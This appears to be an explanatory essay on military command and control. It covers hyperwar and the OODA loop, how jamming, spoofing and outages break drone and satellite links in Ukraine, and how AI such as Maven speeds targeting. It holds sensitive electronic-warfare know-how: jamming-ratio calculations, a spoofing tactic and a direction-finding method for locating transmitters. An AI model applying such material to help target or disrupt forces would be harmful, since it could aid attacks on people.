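# AI, Jamming and Speed in Military Command and Control

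## Command, control and the idea of hyperwar

Command and control is the exercise of authority over military forces. Commanders now exercise much of it over radio and satellite links, which an enemy can jam by transmitting radio energy that prevents a receiver from making out the signal. Armed forces are also using artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it. Jamming can cut a commander off from a force, while faster fighting leaves less time in which contact is useful. Soldiers and scholars disagree about how much people can still decide under both pressures, and how much they should leave to machines.

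An air-defence battery shows both pressures on a small scale. The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, the engagement control station is the only crewed station in a Patriot firing battery during the air battle, and it controls up to eight launchers over a VHF (very high frequency) radio data link. Suppose the rules in force require the commander in that station to approve every shot, and missiles are approaching. The approval rule and the timings that follow are invented, but the arithmetic is typical of the problem.

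Suppose a radar detects a missile 90 seconds before impact, and the crew needs 10 seconds to establish that it is hostile. An interceptor takes 25 seconds to reach the missile and must hit it at least 15 seconds before impact. The launcher therefore has to receive the order within 50 seconds of detection, which leaves the commander 40 seconds to decide. If interference forces the station to repeat the order for 15 seconds before it gets through, the commander has 25 seconds. With four such missiles in the air, the commander has about six seconds for each.

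This interval, called the decision window, starts when the commander learns that a decision is needed and ends when the decision can no longer affect the outcome. If jamming cuts the link completely, the launcher will not fire even if the commander decides correctly. A perfect link does not help if the radar detects the missile only 45 seconds out, because the last useful moment for an order passes five seconds before the crew knows that the missile is hostile. A poor link uses up part of the window.

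### The basic terms

A command link is any radio, satellite or cable connection that carries orders, reports or sensor data between a commander and a force or weapon. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, the retired US Air Force general Clint Hinote (2024) treats command and control as one activity, a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. But it helps to distinguish the two. Command sets the aim and the limits, such as which city to defend and which aircraft to leave alone. Control adjusts the action as events unfold, so it depends on incoming reports as well as outgoing orders. Tempo is the rate at which a force completes cycles of sensing, deciding and acting.

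Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to a machine that can act. With a human in the loop, in Hinote's account, the person must positively agree to each decision. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless the person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without human intervention. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* attaches an American system to each phrase:

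- In the loop: Project Maven, whose software picks out possible targets in drone footage and passes them to people.
- On the loop: Phalanx, a ship's gun that in its autonomous mode selects targets by radar and fires.
- Out of the loop: LOCUST, a project for launching swarms of drones, which operators would struggle to control directly.

LOCUST is a weak example, because a swarm can be hard to steer by hand and still not choose and attack targets on its own. Phalanx is a clearer example, and it shows why the wording matters. When a communications link fails, a weapon that needs human approval to fire does not fire, while one that a human can only veto continues, unless its designers have built in some other rule.

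Armies had to deal with broken communication links long before AI, and their usual remedy is delegation, which gives a subordinate or a machine authority to decide within stated limits without asking again. A battery of the American missile-defence system THAAD can work under centralised, decentralised or autonomous control, according to a system description hosted by The Black Vault. Air forces have considered something similar for their headquarters. In a scheme described in a 2014 NDU Press article, a unit could take over some control by following lost-communication rules that its superiors had set beforehand. Delegation between people has been developed into mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. The definition in the U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016) adds that the subordinate's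 initiative should be "disciplined" and stay within the commander's intent.

### Boyd's OODA loop

Most arguments for speed in war go back to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot and instructor. After retiring as a colonel in 1975, he spent years developing briefings on military history. These briefings made the OODA loop famous. It models decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

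In the loop, the Patriot commander first observes radar tracks, radio reports and the result of the last shot. The commander then orients by making sense of them. A track may be a missile, a decoy or an airliner off its course, and the commander's interpretation depends on training and experience as well as on the data. Next, the commander decides on a response and acts by carrying it out. *Boyd’s OODA Loop*, Air University's clean copy of the diagram, also labels decision "hypothesis" and action "test". The commander's hypothesis is that the track is hostile and that the interceptor will reach it. Firing tests that hypothesis, and the result feeds back into observation.

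Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, called orientation the most important part of the OODA loop because it shapes the way people observe, decide and act. In the diagram, orientation contains genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that combine them. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* notes that the diagram also has arrows from orientation straight to observation and to action. A well-drilled crew can therefore respond to a familiar pattern without a separate decision.

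In the popular version of Boyd's theory, whoever goes round the loop faster wins, and Boyd did say something close to that. He began with air combat, where he thought a fighter pilot gains an advantage by changing speed and direction more abruptly than an opponent can follow. He then generalised the idea, arguing that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary "or, better yet", get inside the adversary's loop. His reason had more to do with the opponent's mind than with speed. Sudden, irregular changes prevent the enemy from forming a picture that matches what is happening, so the enemy overreacts or underreacts to the wrong things. Boyd therefore recommended both compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's, partly by clouding or distorting what the adversary observes.

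AI and jamming fit the two halves of that prescription well. A side can use AI to speed up its own decisions and jamming to slow down its opponent's. In a war between equals, each side will try to do both.

Boyd probably never meant the loop as a simple four-step cycle. Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) counts 319 slides that came before Boyd's last briefing, of which only five use "OODA loop" on its own and none defines it. Boyd defined it on paper only in that last briefing, where he used it to explain how people acquire and revise a stock of practices they can use without thinking. The blogger, who turned Boyd's pencil draft of the diagram into a computer graphic in 1995, argues that if Boyd had meant "observe, then orient, then decide, then act", defining the four words would have been enough. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefings, writes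 in his introduction that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down.

Boyd also equated the loop with the command-and-control process, so that getting inside an enemy's OODA loop meant getting inside the enemy's command and control. But he disliked elaborate systems of explicit reporting, which in his view turned an organisation's attention inward. He preferred commanders and subordinates who already saw things alike and so needed to tell each other less. One of his examples, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, was the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Gavish had a radio network to his three divisional commanders, but he also visited units, listened in on their radio traffic and sent staff officers forward in half-tracks to report. Once, by listening in, he corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a subordinate headquarters. That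 headquarters was in radio contact, but its orientation was wrong, and a quicker loop would have led it to act on the error sooner.

### Hyperwar

In July 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. In the Second World War, "hyperwar" had referred to fighting in many theatres at once. Allen and Husain redefined it as a type of conflict in which, in the wording that American Security Project quotes, "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. They saw this as the loop's limit, with each cycle becoming nearly instantaneous.

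In an extract from their later book, Husain and Allen argue that people can make only so many decisions before they tire, and that each one takes time and attention. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it cheaply onto many machines, so the supply of decisions becomes practically unlimited. They also argue that a small force can beat a large one if it stays stronger at the point of contact until enemy reinforcements can arrive. Finding the right place and time means working through many contingencies, and machines could do this while directing many sensors and weapons at once, massing them for a strike and then scattering them. Machines are also easier to supply than soldiers, since they mainly need energy and ammunition, and losing one does not require a medical rescue.

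Husain and Allen also regard the remotely piloted drone as a halfway stage with obvious defects. The delay on the link makes high-speed air combat difficult, the pilot suffers the stresses of war even at a distance, and the system is "susceptible to jamming". An aircraft that makes its decisions on board does not depend on a link to a pilot. The argument is sound but incomplete, because their drones are meant to fight in coordinated swarms and to draw on central computing when they can reach it. Any radio messages that coordinate the swarm can also be jammed, so the promise of "perfect coordination" looks too strong.

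In hyperwar, people still supply broad, high-level inputs, while machines plan, execute and adapt. In an August 2017 interview published by C4ISRNET, Husain said that commanders could continue to supply intent and that the choice to begin hostilities rests with humans. He thought a person might have to keep approving the use of weapons "for the foreseeable future", especially in peacetime and smaller conflicts. He also warned that too little human control too soon would compromise transparency and safety, while too much would leave a force vulnerable to an enemy with a faster decision loop.

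Husain said in the same interview that hyperwar "is here", but these concessions conflict with the definition, since a war in which a person still pulls the trigger is hardly one with human decisions almost absent. The meaning had loosened further by the time of a talk summarized in Allen and Husain (2021), *AI Will Change War*, where Allen defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advanced technologies. That claim is much easier to defend, but many past wars would also fit it.

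Husain was also the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company with work in autonomous piloting, and SparkCognition Press published the book. Allen sat on the company's board, according to the author note to a later article by Allen and Husain that Taiwan's defence ministry published in translation. Companies that sell AI gain when armed forces believe they must adopt it quickly, so the argument should be judged on its reasons, which are mostly about what machines do well in separate tasks.

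In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) restated the case for hyperwar by reviewing AI's record in perception, decision and action, including the reading of chest X-rays and a simulated dogfight in which an algorithm beat a human F-16 pilot. He did not treat orientation, the part of the loop that Boyd ranked highest, as a separate task. Husain could reply that better perception and endless simulated practice amount to orientation. That may be true for a dogfight, but it is less obviously true for judging whether an enemy's movement is an attack or a bluff. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* makes a similar objection by contrasting hyperwar with the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which describes a military decision as "not merely a mathematical computation".

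### The battlefield singularity

A similar idea circulated in China. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language sources for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and combat. Commanders would then move from in the loop to on the loop, keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision, and machines would do most of the fighting.

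The resemblance to hyperwar is close, but it is weak as independent confirmation because Kania found that PLA writers had followed American military projects in detail and had taken many of their ideas about people and machines from American writings. Their other great inspiration was the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, from which PLA strategists drew lessons for command in war. In Go, however, both players can see the whole board and neither can jam the other.

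Kania was cautious about how widely the PLA held this idea, because she found no formal PLA strategy for AI and thought that views probably differed between technical and command officers. PLA leaders tend to keep authority at the top and to distrust subordinates. This might make AI appeal to them as a way around unreliable people, but it might equally make them unwilling to hand decisions to a machine and risk losing control.

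Military decisions in 2026 are faster, as these writers foresaw. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026) describes AI-enabled systems that rank targets, fuse data from many sensors and shorten the time for decisions. But these writers also expected people to be nearly absent, and that has not happened. According to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026), shore command centres coordinated the drones that sank a retired US warship in autumn 2025. A writer for War on the Rocks argues that true swarming, in which drones divide targets among themselves, has not yet been achieved.

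Hinote expects that in modern combat an overall commander will be unable to communicate consistently with subordinates. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) notes that Marine Corps doctrine already treats degraded communications as a normal condition of war. An order that was right when given may be wrong an hour later, while a force or machine is still acting on it quickly. This raises the question of whether a commander can still decide on, change or cancel an action when communications are poor and events move fast.

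## How command links work and how jamming breaks them

A commander can change or cancel an order only while a command link still reaches the force carrying it out. The link is usually a chain of several connections, and one broken connection is enough to stop the new instruction from getting through.

Suppose a brigade headquarters wants a drone to stop watching a road and fly to a bridge. Four hops might carry that order:

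1. Ground radio. The headquarters transmits the message from an antenna a short distance from its staff.
2. Relay. A radio on a hill receives the message and repeats it to the drone crew, who sit in a valley that the headquarters cannot reach directly.
3. Satellite. The pilot steers towards the bridge, and a terminal beside the pilot sends those commands up to a satellite. The satellite passes them to a ground station, the operator's network works out which satellite is now above the drone, and that satellite sends them down.
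4. Receiver. A receiver on the drone separates the commands from the background noise, and the flight computer turns the aircraft.

The drone's video travels the same route in reverse, first to the pilot and then to the headquarters. Many small drones don't use a satellite, and the pilot's radio reaches them directly or through a second drone that repeats the signal. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Ukrainian crews can turn an ordinary attack drone into such a relay by changing its equipment.

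On a direct radio link, the drone receives commands, and a receiver beside the pilot, perhaps 10 or 20 km away, picks up the video. An enemy has to jam the drone's receiver to stop the commands and the pilot's receiver to stop the video. A pilot can therefore lose the picture but keep control, or still get clear video from a drone that no longer responds.

### Line of sight, bandwidth and delay

Radio waves that can carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block them. Over smooth ground, the maximum range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. An antenna on a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 km away. If the drone descends to 5 metres, the limit falls to about 22 km, and real terrain shortens it further. This is why pilots of attack drones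 tend to lose contact in the final dive, even without jamming.

Bandwidth is the range of frequencies that a signal occupies. Bandwidth and the strength of the signal relative to the noise limit how much data a link can carry each second. Claude Shannon's 1948 formula gives the upper limit as C = B × log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal to noise. A channel one megahertz wide, with a signal 15 times stronger than the noise, can carry at most 4 megabits per second, enough for decent video. If jamming raises the noise to ten times the signal, the limit drops to about 0.14 megabits per second, which is far too little for video, but a 200-character order could in theory still pass in about a hundredth of a second. A headquarters under partial jamming may therefore be able to keep sending orders for some time after it loses the video that shows their effects.

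Delay depends mostly on the type of satellite. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 km above the equator and stays over the same point on the ground. A one-way message travels at least 71,600 km up and back down, which takes about a quarter of a second, so a question and its answer take half a second. Most satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, orbit at around 550 km. The trip up and down takes under four milliseconds at that height, although routing and queuing in the network raise the delay to tens of milliseconds in practice. But each satellite in such a low orbit passes overhead within minutes, so the operator needs thousands of them and must keep handing each user from one to the next.

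The shorter delay of a low-orbit link matters to a pilot steering a drone at a moving truck. At 120 km/h, the drone covers about 17 metres in the half-second between something appearing in front of its camera and the pilot's correction arriving by geostationary link. The delay hardly matters to a commander choosing between two bridges, who loses far more time when a link fails. In the Patriot example above, a half-second exchange would take up about one percent of the 40-second decision window, whereas the 15 seconds of interference took up more than a third. Starlink's failure in July 2025 lasted about two and a half hours, as long as 18,000 exchanges through a geostationary satellite.

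### The jamming ratio

Whether jamming works depends on how strong it is at the receiver compared with the signal. For paths through free space, the textbook ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver is:

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (G_J / G_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter. G_J and G_S are the antenna gains, which measure how strongly the antennas at both ends of each path concentrate energy along it. d_J and d_S are the distances from the jammer and the friendly transmitter to the receiver. The distances are squared because radio power spreads over the surface of a growing sphere.

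If a drone is 10 km from a 1-watt transmitter and 2 km from a 10-watt jammer with an equal antenna, the jammer has ten times the power and is five times closer. The ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is therefore 10 × 1 × 5² = 250. Distance contributes a factor of 25, more than the factor of 10 from power. Engineers would write 250 as about 24 decibels (dB), on a logarithmic scale where 10 dB means a factor of 10 and 20 dB a factor of 100.

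Spread-spectrum radios reduce the effect of jamming. They spread each message over a much wider band than it needs, following a pattern that the receiver also knows. The receiver uses the pattern to reassemble the message, while the jamming stays spread out. A gain of 20 dB divides the effective jamming-to-signal ratio by 100, from 250 to 2.5 (4 dB), so the jamming is still stronger than the signal. If the receiver needs a signal ten times stronger than the interference, the signal is 25 times too weak, compared with 2,500 times too weak without spreading. To get this gain, the radio must occupy 100 times the spectrum or send data at a hundredth of the rate. That lower rate would reduce a 2-megabit-per-second video stream to 20 kilobits per second, which is enough for text and steering commands.

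The ratio also changes as the drone flies. In the table, the same jammer is 12 km from the crew, and the drone flies along the line between them.

| Distance from crew | Distance from jammer | Jamming-to-signal ratio | After 20 dB of spread-spectrum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 8 km | 2.5 (4 dB) | −16 dB |
| 6 km | 6 km | 10 (10 dB) | −10 dB |
| 10 km | 2 km | 250 (24 dB) | 4 dB |
| 11 km | 1 km | 1,210 (31 dB) | 11 dB |

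A receiver that needs the tenfold margin works up to the halfway point and then fails. The crew therefore has good contact over its own trenches but poor contact over the target, where a late order to abort would matter most.

The formula assumes free space. Close to the ground, received power often falls off faster than the square of distance, sometimes nearer the fourth power, which favours whichever transmitter is closer to the receiver. A hill between the jammer and the drone can block enough of the jamming to keep the link working. The formula is best used to compare arrangements, because it cannot predict exactly where a link will drop.

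### Russian jamming in Ukraine

Russia uses both short-range and long-range jammers. The short-range ones sit on vehicles and over dugouts, and only have to break an attacking drone's link over its last few hundred metres. The long-range ones cover a sector. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Russia had about one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front, usually some 7 km behind it. They also estimated that Ukraine was losing around 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming.

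*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and developers, describes the long-range part of Russian jamming as centralised and hierarchical. Russian armies and fleets operate jamming complexes of several kilowatts that create zones of suppression. By the formula, a 5-kilowatt jammer, with 500 times the power of the 10-watt one, can produce the same ratio from about 22 times as far away, or roughly 45 km instead of 2 km. But it needs line of sight, so it may reach a high-flying aircraft and still miss a drone flying just above the trees. This fits the study's finding that these complexes act on satellite communications above an altitude of 2 km.

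According to the study, they "blind" those communications. That looks too strong as a general claim, since Ukraine has used Starlink to fly long-range attack drones because it resists jamming.

Satellite navigation is easier to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. For a jammer 20 km from the receiver, distance alone gives a millionfold advantage in received power. In May 2024, *The Washington Post* reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments which found that fewer than one in ten GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells were hitting their targets after Russia adapted its jamming.

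Ukraine concentrates its own electronic warfare near the front. Kostiuk and colleagues add that Russia has been fitting its navigation receivers with better antennas, which has made plain broadband jamming largely ineffective. Ukrainian units have had to use spoofing, which gives the receiver false coordinates, and corrupted data packets, which overload it.

### Other ways to lose a link

Jamming is only one possible reason a crew's screen might freeze. Different causes have different effects and require different steps to restore contact.

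| Cause | What happens | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Radio energy hides the signal at a receiver. | Contact returns when the receiver moves away or the jammer stops. |
| Spoofing | A receiver accepts a false signal. | The link seems healthy, but the position or time is wrong. |
| Cyberattack | An intruder alters or disables the computers that run the link. | Many terminals fail together, some of them far from any jammer. |
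| Physical attack | A weapon destroys an antenna, cable, ground station or satellite. | One site stays silent until someone replaces the equipment. |
| Supplier outage or refusal | The provider's network fails, or the provider limits or withdraws the service. | The fault follows accounts, regions or speeds. |

Spoofing can be the most dangerous of these for a commander's judgement, because nothing prompts the crew to doubt what they see. But the best-documented failures of satellite links are of the kinds listed in the third and last rows of the table.

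On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, attackers disabled much of the KA-SAT satellite broadband network of the American company Viasat. According to Viasat, they got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The satellite was unharmed. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection, and about 5,800 German wind turbines lost remote monitoring. Viasat stabilised the network within days but was still shipping replacement modems more than a month later, nearly 30,000 in all. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia.

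How much the attack hurt Ukraine's army is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a huge loss in communications at the start of the war. That September he said this had been misunderstood, because the army mainly communicated by landline and the satellite link was a backup. If so, the attack succeeded technically but did limited military damage because the army had another channel.

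Starlink went down around the world for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, without any attack. Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX vice-president in charge of Starlink engineering, blamed the failure of internal software services that run the core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink had failed along the entire front and that crews had flown combat missions without video feeds. Several thousand satellites were still working, but they could not keep the service running because the fault was in the network that connected them.

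### The Starshield speed limits of 2026

The latest disruptions affected Starshield, the more secure military version of Starlink. *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reports that the US Department of Defense manages the service and that Germany pays for Ukraine's contract. Ukrainian units mostly use ordinary Starlink to talk and send data. According to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026), drone pilots use Starshield to steer interceptors into Russia's jet-powered attack drones and to strike targets up to 200 km behind the front.

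After SpaceX blocked Russian users in occupied Ukraine, ordinary terminals began to lose their connection at an average of just over 70 km/h, according to Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones for a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army. He told Militarnyi that Ukrainian military users received special accounts without that limit. On the night of 14 October 2026, those accounts also began to lose their connection, at speeds anywhere from 72 to 161 km/h. The next day the threshold rose to about 160 km/h.

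A Ukrainian corps in the south-east cancelled some missions. It said its drones' Starlink connections could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). At those speeds, a drone flies between 300 and 670 metres without a pilot during a dropout. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile air-defence gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A drone pilot with about six seconds to react could lose all of that time in one dropout.

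The first limit lasted about ten days. On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister reported stable connections above 400 km/h (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*). By then commanders had reported lost drones and disrupted missions. On 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said a 161 km/h limit had been back for several days along the whole front (Reuters, 2026, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*). By 27 November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where it still hampered medium-range strikes, according to military sources cited in Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026).

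Nobody has established who imposed the limits or why. Militarnyi attributes the first to a White House request, made when Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries. Musk at first said that the US government decides such limits. He later wrote that SpaceX had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied in November that any restrictions were in place and cited a technical issue. Lyukov did not rule out a software fault in October. Without knowing the cause, a commander cannot tell whether to wait for a repair, change equipment or seek diplomatic help.

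The military effect is also in dispute. Zelensky said that interceptors couldn't catch jet-powered drones because they lost contact above the limit, and that Russian drones were hitting electrical substations as a result. Safronov (2026), in *Zelensky*, reports that the first limit temporarily made the Bars interceptor unusable. But the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones fell only from 77 to about 74 percent, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026).

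Both can be true, since fighter jets, guns and missiles also shoot down drones and could make up part of the difference. Cook quotes Ukraine's prime minister as expecting up to 6,500 jet drones in November. If October's three-point gap had held throughout that month, about 200 more of them would have got through. The October figure covers only the first limit, so this is a rough guide to the effect of the second.

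A speed limit is in one respect more selective than any jammer, because it cuts off only terminals that move too fast. A headquarters with a parked terminal can therefore stay connected but lose its link to its interceptors.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

Most technical defences work by changing one term of the jamming ratio, and each takes something away in exchange.

Frequency hopping is a form of spread spectrum in which the transmitter and receiver jump together between channels in a secret order. A jammer that has to cover 100 channels can put only a hundredth of its power into each, which gives the 20 dB used above. A smarter enemy will jam 30 of the 100 and ruin nearly a third of the hops, so the radio has to send redundant data to fill the gaps, which lowers its effective data rate. Hopping radios also need shared keys, accurate clocks and a lot of spectrum, which every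 neighbouring unit wants too.

Directional antennas raise the gain term. An antenna that concentrates energy a hundredfold towards its partner gives the link another 20 dB over any jammer outside its beam, which is about 20 degrees wide, but it must track a moving partner. Commands get more protection than video because the drone receives them through an antenna that points back at its crew, away from the enemy. The crew receives video through an antenna that points at the drone and therefore at the enemy's jammers behind it. A satellite terminal points at the sky while ground jammers transmit from the side, which probably explains part of Starlink's resistance to jamming. More elaborate antennas combine several elements to cancel signals from particular directions. An antenna with n elements can cancel at most n − 1 jammers, so the defender may need more elements if the enemy adds jammers.

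Relays shorten the link. In the worked example, a 1-watt relay 2 km from the drone reduces the ratio from 250 to 10, and with 20 dB of spread-spectrum gain the signal regains its tenfold margin. In a mesh network every radio can act as a relay, so the network can route messages around a lost radio. But a relay that receives and repeats on one channel halves the data rate, and any relay has to survive near the front. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian makers of ground robots had tried mesh networks, relay drones and Starlink. The enemy easily detects the relay drones, Starlink loses its connection under foliage, and most of the robots still work within line of sight of their operators.

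Optical links replace radio with a laser. A beam that spreads by one part in a thousand is only about 10 metres wide after 10 km, and a jammer would have to shine into the receiver from almost the same direction. The equipment needs exact aim and a clear line of sight, and fog, smoke and dust block the beam. Starlink's satellites pass data to each other by laser, but above the weather. On the ground, such links suit fixed sites better than moving vehicles.

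Fibre-optic cable can replace the radio link. The drone unrolls a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries commands and video and cannot be jammed. Such drones appeared in large numbers in 2024. They usually fly 10 to 25 km, though Kostiuk and colleagues cite selected reports of 50 and even 65 km. The fibre and its spool weigh roughly a kilogram for every 10 km, so the drone has to carry less explosive or a smaller battery. The fibre can snag or snap, it restricts sharp turns, and an enemy who finds it can sometimes trace it back towards the crew. It protects only the link between pilot and drone, so an order from headquarters still has to reach the pilot by some other route.

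Several fallback channels offer the most general protection, because they also help against cyberattacks and problems with suppliers. If three channels each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together only 0.1 percent of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, however, since two Starlink terminals were no better than one in July 2025, and three radios that share a generator stop together. The Ifri study recommends mixing satellite and ground channels from different providers and treating poor connections as normal. This requires money, training and batteries, and the spare channel is usually narrower than the main one. After the October limits, a large Ukrainian arms maker began to reconsider its reliance on Starlink, but Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, reports that the alternatives all have "massive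 drawbacks". By December other armed forces were looking for alternatives too, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*. Onboard AI guidance lets a drone finish its attack without a link, but it does not restore the commander's contact.

### Being found, and jamming one's own side

The most obvious response to jamming is to transmit with more power. In the worked example, the link fell short by a factor of 25 even after spreading, so a 25-watt transmitter would restore it. But in free space, the enemy could also detect that transmitter from five times as far away.

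A listening post can measure the direction any transmission it receives came from. Two posts some distance apart can each draw a line on a map, and the transmitter lies near the point where the lines cross. With an error of one degree, a post 20 km away misses by about 350 metres, which is close enough for a drone to find the transmitter. A headquarters is conspicuous because many radios transmit from one place and reports from many units converge on it. Staffs try to hide it by sending short bursts at low power, using directional antennas, and placing the antennas far from the people, at the end of a cable. Staying silent also protects the headquarters, but its subordinates then receive no new orders, which is what an enemy wants to achieve by jamming command.

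Jammers reveal their position in the same way, and are easier to detect because they rely on high power. They also interfere with friendly receivers. Both armies in Ukraine build drones from similar commercial parts that use overlapping frequencies, so a jammer that stops Russian drones can stop Ukrainian ones. If a friendly 10-watt jammer is 500 metres from a pilot receiving video from a 1-watt drone 10 km away, and both transmit on the same frequency, the jammer-to-signal ratio at the pilot's receiver is 10 × 20² = 4,000, or 36 dB. That is 16 times the ratio the enemy jammer produced at the drone in the earlier example.

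Units can avoid jamming their own drones by reserving frequencies for them or by switching jammers off while they pass. But an enemy who discovers the reserved frequencies can fly drones on them, and enemy drones can also get through while the jammers are off. Neighbouring units have to agree on these arrangements and revise them as frequencies change, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukraine's less centralised system had trouble with this coordination. Much of the coordination has to take place over the same radio links that the jammers disrupt.

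## How AI speeds up military planning and targeting

Even with a perfect communications link, a headquarters needs time to work out what to order. AI can now do parts of that work in seconds. The gain is clearest in targeting, where a force finds something to attack, chooses a weapon for it and checks the result.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divide targeting in different ways, but eight steps cover most of it. Suppose an enemy missile launcher is parked among trees, and the nearest suitable cruise missile is 320 km away. The timings in the table are invented, except for the 16 minutes for matching by hand, which come from an Air Force experiment described below.

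| Step | What happens | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | A drone or satellite photographs the area and sends the images. | 10 min | 10 min |
| Detect | An analyst or a program spots a vehicle under the trees. | 30 min | 1 min |
| Identify | Analysts establish that it is a launcher. | 20 min | 5 min |
| Match | The staff picks a weapon that can reach and destroy it. | 16 min | 1 min |
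| Review | Officers and lawyers check the attack against the law and the rules of engagement. | 15 min | 15 min |
| Approve | The commander decides. | 5 min | 5 min |
| Strike | The missile flies to the target. | 24 min | 24 min |
| **Time to impact** | | **120 min** | **61 min** |
| Assess | A drone or satellite looks again, and analysts judge the damage. | 30 min | 20 min |

AI speeds up detection most, because software can search every image as it arrives, while an analyst watches one screen at a time. It speeds up identification less, because a launcher under trees can look much like a lorry, and someone may have to compare the picture with radio intercepts or earlier sightings. Matching weapons to targets is largely arithmetic with ranges, fuel and stocks, which suits a computer.

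The remaining steps have other limits. A satellite has to pass over the area before there is an image to search, and a missile flying at 800 km/h needs 24 minutes to cover 320 km. Reviewers also have to apply the law, and Watson lists its main rules as distinction, which allows attacks only on military targets; proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain; and feasible precautions. Software can count the houses near the launcher, but a commander still has to judge, in good faith and on the information available, whether the harm would be excessive.

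In this example, AI cuts detection, identification and matching from 66 minutes to 7, more than a ninefold gain, yet the time to impact only halves. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict the benefit of speeding up part of a program, gives the general result. If the steps that take up a share p of the original time become s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

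1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here the software speeds up 55% of the cycle (p = 0.55) by a factor of about 9.4 (s), so the whole cycle runs about twice as fast. Even instant software would make it only 2.2 times as fast. A claim that AI makes targeting ten times faster therefore means little unless we know how much of the cycle the AI covers.

### From detection to strike on one screen

Project Maven began with drone footage in 2017 and now includes the Maven Smart System, a platform that puts most of the cycle on one screen. The data company Palantir is the platform's main software integrator. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how the system works from public demonstrations, reporting and company documents.

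The user sees a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the map drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. When the user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches its effects through the same system.

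Much of the gain comes from joining up older systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, analysts could work up to 33 times faster under Amdahl's law, but legal review and flight times would stay the same.

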